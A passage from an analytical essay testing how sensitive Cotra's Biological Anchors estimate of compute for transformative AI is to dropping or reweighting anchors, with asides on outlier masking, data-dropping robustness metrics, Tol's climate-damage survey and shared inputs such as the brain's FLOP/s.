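An estimate's influence depends on both its weight and its distance from the mean. The lifetime and evolution anchors are the extremes, both about 6.5 OOMs from the mean of 34.55, but evolution has twice the weight. Removing it lowers the mean by 0.81, while removing the lifetime anchor raises it by only 0.39. Of the six anchors, the short-horizon network has the most influence. It is only 3.5 OOMs from the mean, but it has 22% of the weight, and removing it moves the mean by 1.01.

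To find how far removing a set of estimates moves the average, the forecaster adds up w(m − x) for the removed estimates and divides the total by the remaining weight. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) derive an exact formula for the slope of a fitted line, which reduces to this rule for a weighted average. They point out that a set can be influential because its estimates pull strongly in one direction or because it contains much of the weight that kept the result stable.

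The medium-horizon network is an example of the second kind. Its estimate is almost exactly the mean, so removing it alone changes the mean by only 0.03, less than removing any other anchor does. But removing the short-horizon network raises the mean by 1.0, and removing both raises it by 1.8, the largest change from removing any pair. A forecaster who only removed anchors one at a time would conclude that the medium-horizon network has little effect on the mean.

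### Removing the six anchors

The table gives the changes in years at two rates of growth in effective compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but actual growth was 10.7-fold. One OOM takes 1.8 years at the expected rate and just under a year at the actual rate. The earlier calculations used three years per OOM, which corresponds to 2.2-fold growth a year, from Cotra's trends for the years after 2025.

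| Anchors removed | Mean of the exponents | Change (OOMs) | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× | Weighted median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.55 | | | | 3e34 |
| Lifetime | 34.93 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 3e34 |
| Short-horizon | 35.56 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.0 | 3e34 |
| Genome | 34.68 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 3e34 |
| Medium-horizon | 34.58 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 3e33 |
| Long-horizon | 33.85 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3e34 |
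| Evolution | 33.74 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 3e34 |
| Lifetime and evolution | 34.12 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 3e34 |
| Two from each end | 34.23 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 3e34 |
| All except medium-horizon | 34.48 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon and evolution | 32.76 | −1.8 | −3.2 | −1.7 | 3e33 |
| Lifetime and short-horizon | 36.14 | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.5 | 3e34 |
| Lifetime, short-horizon and genome | 36.62 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +2.0 | 3e34 |
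| The three network anchors | 35.39 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.8 | 3e33 |
| The network anchors and genome | 36.67 | +2.1 | +3.8 | +2.1 | 1e41 |

Scott Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that the estimate barely changes without the other anchors is correct for the centre of the estimate. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor lowers the mean by 0.07 OOMs, which is about six weeks at the slower growth rate and three at the faster. Removing anchors from only one end changes the mean much more. It falls by 1.8 OOMs without the two highest anchors and rises by 1.6 without the two lowest.

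Removing estimates one at a time also understates the effect of removing several from the same side. Removing the long-horizon network lowers the mean by 0.7 and removing evolution lowers it by 0.8, but removing both lowers it by 1.8 rather than 1.5, because once one is removed, the other has a larger share of the remaining weight.

The weighted median stays at 3e34 in most rows. It moves only if the forecaster removes the medium-horizon anchor or both of the anchors above it. This result depends on leaving out the 10% that Cotra gave to "none of these". If the forecaster keeps that 10% throughout as a value above all the anchors, removing the two highest anchors no longer moves the median. But removing the three lowest raises it 3.5 OOMs to 1e38, because the 30% on the medium horizon is slightly less than half of the remaining 65%.

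The result depends heavily on one formula. Four of the anchors, with 75 of the 90 points of weight, use Cotra's equation for how much training data a network needs. Removing these four as a group leaves only the lifetime and evolution anchors, which are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and the median becomes the evolution anchor because it has the larger weight.

The years in the table assume constant growth, which no developer can sustain indefinitely. Fast growth also turns large differences in compute estimates into small differences in dates. At 10.7-fold annual growth, even the deletions that move the mean by two OOMs, a factor of 100 in compute, change the date by only about two years.

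### Searching for the smallest set

Six anchors allow 62 different deletions, not counting the removal of none or all of them, and a spreadsheet can test every one. Suppose the forecaster concludes that a developer could reach the central requirement in the 2040s, based on a rough trend of 3.4 OOMs a decade from 1e28 FLOP in 2025. The mean of 34.55 gives about 2044. The date would fall outside the 2040s only if the mean dropped below 33.1 or rose to 36.5 or more.

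No single deletion does this. Removing two anchors does so only if they are the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which are both high and together have 28% of the weight. Removing them moves the date to about 2039, so the conclusion holds if any one anchor is removed but not if both of these are. Moving the date to 2050 or later requires removing at least three anchors, and of the sets that do so, the three lowest anchors have the least total weight.

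Removing estimates never increases the weight of one remaining estimate relative to another, so it tests only some of the changes a forecaster might make. Cotra wrote that she could see how someone might lower her 80% for the long-horizon network or anything needing less compute to about one third. If the 90% for the evolution anchor or anything needing less compute stays the same, the evolution anchor's weight rises from 10% to 57%. With the other anchors in their old proportions, the mean rises to 38.3 and the median to 1e41. She also thought that 25% on "none of these" would be defensible, and that change leaves the median at 3e34. A forecaster should try such alternative weights as well as removing estimates.

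### What evidence removes

So far, evidence has only been able to remove the lowest anchors. If a developer trains a model with 1e28 FLOP of effective compute and the economy does not change, requirements of 1e28 FLOP or less become less likely. But the result gives no reason to favor 1e34 over 1e41, since the run was far too small to test either. Only a success could count against the high anchors, and by then the forecast would no longer be needed. For example, a transformative model trained with 1e32 FLOP would rule out every larger requirement.

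Estimating how far developers have come requires extrapolation. Astral Codex Ten puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 1e23 FLOP. It reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has since grown 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year. Six years of this growth bring effective compute to about 1.5e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Applying the same growth rates to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023 gives about 1e27 actual FLOP in 2026, or about 7e29 in 2020 terms. Neither figure describes a particular training run, and both assume that the trend of the early 2020s has continued.

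On these figures, developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 by one or two orders of magnitude and are one or two short of the short-horizon anchor's 1e31. If the forecaster deletes each anchor once developers pass its median, she would drop the lifetime anchor now, and the mean would rise to 34.93. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, she would drop the short-horizon anchor in one to two years, raising the mean to 36.14, and the genome anchor two to three years after that.

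Deleting whole anchors this way is too crude, because each one is a wide distribution and training runs test only its lower part. Cotra's cut-off was gradual, and the same rule can start at 1e29 FLOP instead of 1e23. The calculation uses the same normal curve as before for the lifetime anchor, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and a standard deviation of 4.5 for the others. At that second width, Cotra's original cut-off removes 10% of the short-horizon distribution, which is the share she reported.

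| Anchor | Share removed by a cut-off that starts at 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 86% |
| Short-horizon | 50% |
| Genome | 30% |
| Medium-horizon | 23% |
| Long-horizon | 7% |
| Evolution | 2% |

The forecaster then lowers each anchor's weight in proportion to what it has lost since Cotra's original cut-off. The lifetime anchor falls from 5 points to about 1, and the short-horizon network from 20 to about 11. The mean of the exponents rises to 35.4, and would rise further if she also recalculated each anchor's median after the cut. The weighted median stays at 3e34.

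This may overstate the evidence in one respect. Cotra faded the cut-off out over four OOMs because AlphaStar had been so cheap to train, but developers now spend much more on their largest runs, so there is less room to scale beyond them. Fading the cut-off out over two OOMs instead gives a mean of 35.2.

Recent runs are also weaker evidence than old ones, because companies might take years to reorganise around a transformative model. A forecaster could therefore reasonably start the cut-off at the largest run of two or three years ago.

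### Outliers that hide each other

Tests that remove one estimate at a time can fail when there are two or more outliers. Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the 1980s literature on outlier detection.

For example, suppose seven forecasters give exponents of 31, 32, 32, 33, 33, 34 and 41. A common check, Grubbs' test, divides the largest distance from the mean by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 33.7 and the standard deviation is 3.4, so the score for 41 is 2.17. The threshold for seven values at the 5% level is 2.02, so the test marks 41 as an outlier. If an eighth forecaster gives 42, the mean rises to 34.8 and the standard deviation to 4.3. The highest score falls to 1.70, below the new threshold of 2.13, and the test finds no outliers.

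*The problem of masking*, a page in the manual for GraphPad's statistics software, shows the same effect with two datasets that differ in a single point. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the test is meant for a single outlier and recommends other tests when there may be more.

Removing one estimate at a time has the same weakness. In the list of eight, removing 41 lowers the mean by 0.9 OOMs and removing 42 lowers it by 1.0, because the other outlier still pulls the mean up. Removing both lowers it by 2.25. With a threshold of 1.5 OOMs, a forecaster who tested only single removals would report that the mean is stable.

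One remedy is to remove the most influential estimate, recalculate everything, and then remove the most influential remaining estimate. Huang and colleagues compared this stepwise method with faster approximations for regression, which fits a line through data. Several of these approximations, including methods that add up the effects of single deletions, missed cases where a few points decided the result. Only the stepwise method passed all their tests.

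The stepwise method can still go wrong because it never puts back an estimate it has removed. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points and a sloping line. The method first removes the point with the largest individual influence. Removing three of the other four points together would make the line completely flat, but the method can no longer find that set because it has already removed a point outside it.

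A forecaster with a short list can avoid the problem by testing the removal of every possible combination of estimates. Twenty estimates give about a million combinations, which a computer can check in seconds. With larger datasets this soon takes too long. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that, at a microsecond per set, testing every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days, and every set of 11 about four and a half years. Their algorithm finds the most influential set of a given size without trying them all, but it works only for results that can be written as a certain kind of ratio, such as a weighted mean.

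### Finding a few influential points among thousands

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a fast approximation for large studies in economics. It asks how much a conclusion can change if the analyst drops a small share of the data, such as 0.1% or 1%, choosing the points that do the most damage. The method works as follows:

1. Give every data point a weight of 1, so that dropping a point means setting its weight to 0.
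2. Calculate how fast the result changes as each point's weight changes slightly. This is the point's influence score.
3. Sort the points by score and add up the scores that push the result in the chosen direction, until the total is large enough to change the conclusion.
4. Drop those points and run the original analysis again.

The last step matters because the first three give only an approximation. If the new analysis reverses the conclusion, the analyst knows that removing those estimates is enough to reverse it, although removing fewer might also be enough.

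For a weighted mean, the influence score of an estimate is w(m − x), which is the exact rule without the division by the remaining weight. Adding the scores of the dropped estimates approximates the change in the mean well when the analyst drops very little. Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very accurate in a simulation when the share dropped was below 2.5%. It would be poor for the six anchors. The scores of the long-horizon and evolution anchors add up to a fall of 1.3 OOMs, but the true fall is 1.8 because the two have 28% of the weight.

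One of their examples is a set of seven randomised trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. The largest trial, with 16,561 households in Mexico, estimated that access to loans lowered business profit by about 4.5, with a standard error of 5.9, so the effect could easily have been zero. Dropping a single household turned the estimate positive. Dropping 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changed it to a statistically significant increase of 7.0, with a standard error of 2.5. In all seven trials, dropping less than 1% of the households could change either the sign of the estimate or whether it was significant.

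An analyst could not have found those 15 households by trial and error. According to Huang and colleagues, testing every set of 16 out of 16,500 would take more than 1e46 years at one second per set.

Trimming extreme values beforehand does not necessarily make a result less sensitive to removing observations. Broderick and colleagues also examined a study of cash payments to poor Mexican families, in which the researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption. Changing the sign of the effect on the families who received the money required dropping between 2% and 7% of the observations. For their better-off neighbours, to whom the exclusion applied, dropping three observations made the estimated effect lose its statistical significance in each of the two main periods.

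They conclude that this fragility arises when the effect is small compared with the variation in the data, even without outliers or a faulty model, and that it persists however large the sample becomes. They suggest treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it. For compute estimates, that population would be a slightly different list of forecasters or anchors.

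Judging how much influence is too much is harder. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) notes that existing methods measure how far a result moves but offer little guidance on how to interpret the movement. In one of its examples, the finding that rugged terrain holds back economic development everywhere except in Africa might depend on two small island nations. With six anchors, deleting any of them will change the result somewhat, which is another reason to fix the threshold in advance.

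### One estimate that bent a curve

A survey of climate damages shows how a single estimate can determine a result, and how errors elsewhere can hide this. In 2009 the economist Richard Tol collected 14 estimates of how global warming would affect the world economy and fitted a curve through them, which rose before it fell. Tol concluded that the benefits of warming peaked at about 1.1°C, with a standard deviation of 0.7°C. A journalist later cited the survey as evidence that climate change would do more good than harm until around 2080.

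The rise depended heavily on one estimate from an earlier paper by Tol himself, a 2.3% gain at 1°C of warming. As a simplified example, suppose the impact at T degrees is aT + bT², so that it is zero without warming. The 2009 survey also listed a loss of 0.9% at 2.5°C. The only curve of this form that passes through both points peaks at 1.15°C, very close to Tol's result. In this example, only the 2.3% gain makes the curve rise.

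The survey also contained errors. Tol (2014), in *Correction and Update*, explained that two estimates in his table had lost their minus signs, and that one of these errors had also entered the figure and the analysis. According to a London School of Economics page (LSE, 2014), the table listed one study's estimated loss of 2.5% of GDP as a gain of 2.5%. Beside this false gain, a genuine estimate of a 2.3% gain did not look unusual. Tol had written in 2009 that no estimate was an obvious outlier.

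*A whole fleet of gremlins*, a post on a statistics blog, suggests that the errors may have reinforced each other. Tol's positive estimate could have made other positive results seem plausible to him, so he was less likely to notice the wrong signs, which then made his own estimate seem ordinary. With the signs corrected, every estimate except his showed a loss or an effect close to zero.

Tol's correction also added two older estimates that he had overlooked and five newer ones, bringing the total to 21 in *Replication data for Correction and Update* (2014). The peak at 1.1°C disappeared from the new curve. Tol acknowledged that two of the additions, a loss of more than 11% at 3.2°C and a loss of only 4.6% at 5.4°C, destroyed the fit of his model. The correction still contained mistakes, such as listing the 0.9% loss at 2.5°C when the original study had estimated it for 3.0°C. In the simplified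 calculation, using the right temperature moves the peak from 1.15°C to about 1.4°C.

The blog post also objects to Tol's method. Tol treated each study as a point scattered at random around one true curve, although the studies came from different models, each of which implied its own curve. On that view, a gain of 2.3% and a loss of 11% reflect two different models of the economy, and a line through both does not describe either model.

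A forecaster should check every estimate against its source before testing how the result changes when estimates are removed, and repeat the tests after each correction, because a mistake in one estimate can hide the influence of another.

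## Telling agreement from cancelling extremes

If a forecaster subtracts the weighted mean from each estimate, multiplies each difference by the estimate's weight, and adds the results, the total is always zero. High and low anchors therefore offset each other in every list of estimates, but the size of the weighted differences varies from list to list.

An estimate's pull is its weight times its distance from the mean in OOMs, w × |x − m|. The estimates below the mean have the same total pull as those above it. This shared total, the list's opposite pull, is half the weighted average distance from the mean. For the six anchors, whose mean exponent is 34.55, it is about 1.3 OOMs.

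| Anchor | Distance from the mean (OOMs) | Share of the weight | Pull (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | −6.5 | 6% | 0.36 down |
| Short-horizon | −3.5 | 22% | 0.79 down |
| Genome | −1.1 | 11% | 0.12 down |
| Medium-horizon | −0.1 | 33% | 0.02 down |
| Long-horizon | +3.5 | 17% | 0.58 up |
| Evolution | +6.5 | 11% | 0.72 up |

The evolution anchor shifts the combined estimate twice as much as the lifetime anchor does, and most of what offsets it comes from the short-horizon neural network anchor. Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors (evolution and lifetime) cancel out is therefore not literally right.

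The opposite pull also limits how stable the mean can be. If the forecaster discards every estimate above the mean, the mean falls by the opposite pull divided by the remaining weight. For the anchors that is 1.29 / 0.72, which matches the 1.8 OOMs from the deletion test. The remaining weight is always less than 1, so discarding all the estimates on either side moves the mean by more than the opposite pull. A forecaster who set her threshold at one OOM therefore knows, without running the deletion test, that discarding either side would move the anchors' mean by more than her threshold.

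Comparing lists with the same centre helps show whether 1.3 is large. Suppose six estimates had Cotra's weights but exponents of 33.7, 34.0, 34.4, 34.5, 35.2 and 35.4. Their mean would also be 34.55, and all of them would lie within one OOM of it.

| List | Mean exponent | Opposite pull (OOMs) | Weight within 1 OOM of the mean | Mean after discarding everything above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented six | 34.55 | 0.2 | 100% | 34.3 |
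| Cotra's six anchors | 34.55 | 1.3 | 33% | 32.8 |
| Weight spread evenly from 28 to 41 | 34.5 | 1.6 | 15% | 31.3 |
| Two equal estimates, at 28 and 41 | 34.5 | 3.25 | 0% | 28 |

The anchors are much closer to the even spread than to the invented list. Their opposite pull is only a fifth smaller than that of the even spread, which someone might write down if they knew only the two ends of the range.

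### How Cotra's choices produced the balance

The pulls above and below the mean must be equal, but the mean doesn't have to fall on the medium-horizon anchor. Measured from that anchor, the lower anchors pull the mean down by 1.24 OOMs and the higher ones pull it up by 1.31. Alexander's claim amounts to this near-equality, which came from where Cotra put the anchors as well as how she weighted them.

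The positions are symmetric partly because of how Cotra defined the categories. She divided the possible horizons into three, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, and made each cover three OOMs of subjective time, so the short- and long-horizon networks had to land about 3.5 OOMs on either side of the medium one. The lifetime and evolution anchors are at equal distances only because she raised just one of them.

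The weights began with her cumulative judgements of 90% and 80%. Cotra then divided up the 80%, the share for the long-horizon network and anything cheaper:

- The lifetime anchor got 5%. Besides the evidence from small training runs, she pointed out that machines consistently need many more examples than people to learn a comparable skill.
- The short-horizon network got 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the cost of training.
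- The genome anchor got 10%. She doubted that anyone could quickly design a network as compact as a genome, but thought the genome's size might indicate how much of the training data needs a long horizon.
- The medium-horizon network got 30%. If the natural horizon is several months, she found it more plausible that researchers could shorten it by two or three OOMs than by five or six.

The other weights were whatever remained, which put 35% below the medium-horizon anchor, 30% on it and 35% above it, counting "none of these". Nothing in her reasoning suggests she was aiming for symmetry. If she had kept both cumulative judgements but given the medium horizon 20%, the long-horizon network would have had 25% and the mean would be 34.9. With 40%, the mean would be 34.2.

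The mean and the median also balance under different treatments of "none of these". The 35/30/35 split puts the median exactly in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's weight, but it counts the 10% on "none of these" as above that anchor. The mean balances only if the forecaster leaves that 10% out, which moves the median off the middle. If she enters it at 1e45 FLOP instead, the upward pull from the medium-horizon anchor rises to 2.2 OOMs and the downward pull falls to 1.1.

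### Signs that extremes are holding the centre in place

The clearest sign of cancelling extremes is a central estimate that changes little when the forecaster deletes estimates from both ends but moves much more when she deletes them from only one. Deleting two anchors from each end lowers the mean exponent by 0.3, while deleting only the two highest lowers it by 1.8. In the invented list, the same deletions lower it by 0.1 and 0.3.

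A second sign of cancelling extremes is that little of the probability lies near the centre, but this can also happen when the estimates agree and each is very uncertain. If the anchors' distributions are bell curves with the same widths as in the calculation of the moving cut-off, about 14% of the combined probability lies within one OOM of the mean. If all six anchors had the same median and a standard deviation of 4.5 OOMs, the share would still be only 18%, so most of the thinness at the centre comes from Cotra's uncertainty about each anchor and only a little from the distance between them. A forecaster should therefore compare the share with what it would be if her estimates agreed. By this test, the two narrow estimates 13 OOMs apart do disagree, because the share near the centre was 0.3% instead of 38%.

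Small changes in the weights reveal more. Moving ten points of weight from the short-horizon network to the evolution anchor raises the mean by 10/90 × 10, or 1.1 OOMs, which takes more than three years to cover at 3.4 OOMs per decade. The same move in the invented list raises the mean by 0.16 OOMs. A ten-point difference is modest compared with the differences among Epoch AI's staff when they weighted whole models.

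The pulls can also be used to estimate how much errors in the weights would affect the mean. If each weight could independently be off by about half its value in either direction, the typical error in the mean is roughly half the square root of the sum of the squared pulls. That is 0.6 OOMs for the anchors and 0.1 for the invented list. An error of 0.6 OOMs is about two years of growth on the slower trend, or about seven months if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so a mean that relies on extremes cancelling can still be good enough for some purposes.

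The median is much less sensitive, and the ten-point move doesn't affect it. With "none of these" included, the median would leave the medium-horizon anchor only if more than 15 points crossed that anchor in either direction.

Finally, the forecaster can check whether anything besides the weights supports the central value. The medium-horizon anchor has some independent support. Cotra pointed out that parts of law, medicine, consulting and venture capital consist of fairly separate problems that take hours or days, so a model could learn them without waiting months for feedback. But her simple model of a task that mixes skills with different horizons doesn't point to the medium horizon in particular.

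In that model the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds in steps of ten. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes with q at 0.8 and 4.4 years with q at 0.2. Repeating the calculation for other values puts the average in the medium category, from 17 minutes to about 12 days, when q is between roughly 0.54 and 0.8. If every value of q were equally likely, the short, medium and long categories would get 20%, 26% and 54%. Dividing the 65 points of the three network anchors in those proportions raises the mean from 34.55 to 35.6. There is no particular reason to treat every q as equally likely or to favour the middle values.

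Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which isn't based on the brain, comes closest to outside support for Cotra's centre. Converted to 2020 algorithms at 0.4 OOMs a year, its upper bound is about 8e35 FLOP and its corrected figure is about 1e33, on either side of that centre. This is mild evidence for the centre, because the method's answer varies by about 13 OOMs depending on the length of text that must pass as human-written, so it would have been compatible with almost any centre in the range.

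### Was the balance skill or luck?

Alexander left open whether the method had worked as intended or had been lucky. One way to test for luck is to choose the weights at random. If every possible division of the weight among the six anchors were equally likely, the mean would land within one OOM of the medium-horizon anchor 46% of the time, and within half an OOM 24% of the time. Cotra's mean is within 0.07 OOM, which random weights would achieve about 3% of the time. The very close match was therefore partly due to her weights or to chance, but a match within one OOM was nearly as likely as not once she had placed the anchors symmetrically.

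"Working as intended" also requires the average to be near the true requirement. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks Bio Anchors did get close to the real value. His evidence is that when the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030, which Alexander says matches current expectations. But a date is a poor test of the requirement when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020, a developer reaches the mean of the six anchors in about 2031. Without the two highest anchors the year is 2029 or 2030, and without the two lowest it is about 2033. Averages more than three OOMs apart therefore all give dates that would pass as a match, and current expectations are themselves forecasts.

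Alexander's view of the horizon also counts against centring the estimate on the medium anchor. He cites the AI Futures forecasters' guess that serious self-improvement needs AI that can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months, and concludes that all three horizon anchors were off by at least an order of magnitude. With a horizon of one month, Cotra's formula would give about 2e36 FLOP, nearly two orders of magnitude above the medium-horizon median. The conversion is loose because her horizon is not a task length, but anyone who accepts it should expect the balance point to be too low.

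### If the extremes are bounds

A defender of the method can reply that balance is what one should expect. Holden Karnofsky, who was Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defends her method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he calls it perfectly reasonable to reject the evolution figure as a median estimate, but not to dismiss it as irrelevant, because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

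One defence of the balance is that the extremes cancel because the forecaster is equally uncertain in both directions. Suppose she is confident that the requirement lies between two bounds but has little idea where. If she spreads her probability evenly over the OOMs between them, the centre falls at the midpoint. The six anchors fit this reading fairly well, since an even spread from 1e28 to 1e41 has nearly the same centre, and its extremes pull on that centre in opposite directions nearly as strongly as the anchors' extremes do.

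However, a midpoint of this kind adds no information beyond the bounds, and it moves by half of any change in either one. If the upper bound were Erdil's 1e45 FLOP instead of 1e41, the midpoint would rise by two OOMs, whereas the same change would raise Cotra's weighted mean by only 0.44. The lower bound also rises as training runs grow. If it rises by about one OOM a year, the midpoint rises by half an OOM a year, and the projected date gets about six months later every year. A forecaster who defends the balance in this way should present the range as her result, rather than the midpoint.

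### If the anchors carry no information

The harshest reading is that the anchors have so little to do with the true requirement that their balance shows nothing. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues with Open Philanthropy, Hans Moravec and an imaginary later forecaster. He says that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that comparing the totals is useless. As an analogy, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

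He also does not think that combining several such estimates helps. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he writes, although one of the estimates may be right by coincidence if they are spread widely enough. The reply to Alexander's 2026 review takes a similar view.

Suppose the forecaster adds two nonsense estimates to Cotra's list, one 20 OOMs below the mean and one 20 OOMs above, with five points of weight each. The mean doesn't move, and it still doesn't move much if she deletes the pair. A mean that stays stable when extremes are deleted from both sides therefore doesn't show that the anchors are sensible. The opposite pull does rise when she adds the pair, from 1.3 to 2.2 OOMs, but a large pull can also come from sensible people who disagree.

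How close a comparison has to be depends on its purpose, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that the anchors are useless. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution and human research take different paths through the space of possible designs, so anyone who uses one to predict the other has to show that they are connected. Karnofsky answered that "A and B are very different" is no knockdown objection to guessing that B will need no more compute than A. A forecaster who treats evolution's compute as an upper bound has to believe only that researchers will do no worse than natural selection. It is much harder to defend treating it as the median of a hypothesis with 10% of the probability, because she then has to believe there is some chance that researchers will do about as badly as natural selection.

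Alexander points out that since 2020 the scaling laws have mostly held, and no new paradigm of the kind he took Yudkowsky to be predicting has replaced them. This is evidence that effective compute is a useful measure of progress, which Yudkowsky had doubted, but it doesn't favour an estimate of 3e34 FLOP over one of 1e32 or 1e36.

In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy defends its median by saying that errors are equally likely in either direction. Yudkowsky's other objection is that an estimate based on rerunning evolution was predictably too high, because people keep finding methods that need less compute and seldom forget them. If he is right about the two anchors above the centre, and both come down by three OOMs, the mean falls by 0.8 OOMs while the weighted median stays at 3e34. The upward and downward pulls are equal around both the old mean and the new one, so their equality can't show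 that the high anchors were too high.

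## Errors that all the estimates share

If all six of Cotra's anchors were three orders of magnitude too high, the mean of their exponents would also be three too high, but deleting any one of them would change the mean by the same amount as before. The effect of a deletion depends only on the estimate's weight and its distance from the mean, and adding three to every exponent changes neither. The opposite pulls and the outlier tests would also stay the same, because they depend only on the distances between estimates. These tests can find an error only if some estimates have it and others don't.

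### How many independent estimates a list is worth

Averaging helps because independent mistakes partly offset each other. Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity and their errors are of similar size. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

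n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Six estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other count as only 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent estimates. In general, if each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of r, the mean squared error of the average of n estimates is σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n). Dividing σ² by this gives the effective number of independent estimates, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − r)/n but doesn't change r, so the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

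| Correlation of errors | 6 estimates | 20 estimates | 100 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each forecaster's typical error is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), averaging six independent forecasts reduces the error to 0.8 OOMs. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of six has an error of 1.5 OOMs, and with a thousand forecasters it would still be 1.4 OOMs.

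Nobody can measure r for the compute requirement, because the error in each estimate isn't known yet. A forecaster has to judge r from how people arrived at their numbers. The formula also assumes that all the estimates are of the same quantity, so it applies better to several forecasters' totals than to Cotra's anchors, which are rival hypotheses. For the anchors, it is more useful to check how many of them each input affects.

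### One brain figure behind five anchors

All of Cotra's anchors except evolution depend on her figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy mentions that her investigation draws on his analysis. Davidson's model and GATE, which start from her method, depend on that figure too.

If the brain actually performs ten times as much computation as she assumed, the anchors move by different amounts:

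- The lifetime anchor multiplies the figure by 32 years and moves by 1 OOM.
- The genome anchor also moves by 1 OOM, because the model performs ten times as much computation per subjective second but has the same number of parameters.
- The three network anchors move by 1.8 OOMs. Cotra set the number of parameters at about a thirtieth of the FLOP per subjective second, so the model also gets ten times as many parameters. The training data it needs grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, which adds another 0.8 OOMs.
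- The evolution anchor doesn't move, because it counts the computation in worms' nervous systems.

With Cotra's weights, the mean of the exponents rises by (65 × 1.8 + 10 × 1 + 5 × 1)/90, or 1.5 OOMs. Removing any single anchor changed the mean by at most 1.0. The weighted median, which stayed at 3e34 FLOP in most of the deletion tests, rises by 1.8 OOMs.

Carlsmith found any value from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible with his main method. The table shows how the centre changes across that range. It omits the cut-off for small training runs, which would raise the lowest rows.

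| Brain computation (FLOP/s) | Mean of the exponents | Weighted median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 31.6 | 8e30 |
| 1e14 | 33.1 | 5e32 |
| 1e15 (Cotra) | 34.5 | 3e34 |
| 1e16 | 36.0 | 2e36 |
| 1e17 | 37.5 | 1e38 |

Removing every anchor that depends on the brain figure doesn't solve the problem, because only the evolution anchor remains, at 1e41 FLOP. Cotra allowed for uncertainty in the brain figure by giving it a wide distribution, which widens the distributions of the anchors that depend on it. A test of only the six medians leaves out that uncertainty.

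Other inputs are shared too. This table shows what a tenfold increase in each one does to the centre.

| Input | Anchors it affects | Share of the weight | Change in the mean (OOMs) | Change in the median (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | All except evolution | 89% | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| Compute an AI needs relative to a brain | All except lifetime | 94% | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| Training data for a given number of parameters | Networks and genome | 83% | +0.8 | +1.0 |
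| Parameters for a given amount of computation | Networks | 72% | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Computation of a worm | Evolution | 11% | +0.1 | 0 |

The assumption about how much compute an AI needs relative to a brain affects estimates with the most combined weight, and Cotra had little direct evidence for it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimates that AI would be about 2.5 OOMs worse than the brain, give or take one. The estimate came from comparing human technology with its natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and from the energy efficiency of a computer chip. In *Open Thread 422*, Scott Alexander passed on David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

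The objection matters because Cotra's requirement is for 2020 algorithms, and she lowers it for every year of progress after that. If the comparisons describe the algorithms of another year, she counts progress from the wrong date. At a threefold gain a year, a ten-year mismatch would be an error of 4.8 orders of magnitude. The actual error may be smaller, because Cotra's final figure for a model's computation is only one order of magnitude above the brain's, so she doesn't seem to have carried over the full 2.5 orders of magnitude. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed the problem.

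### When better algorithms raise the estimate

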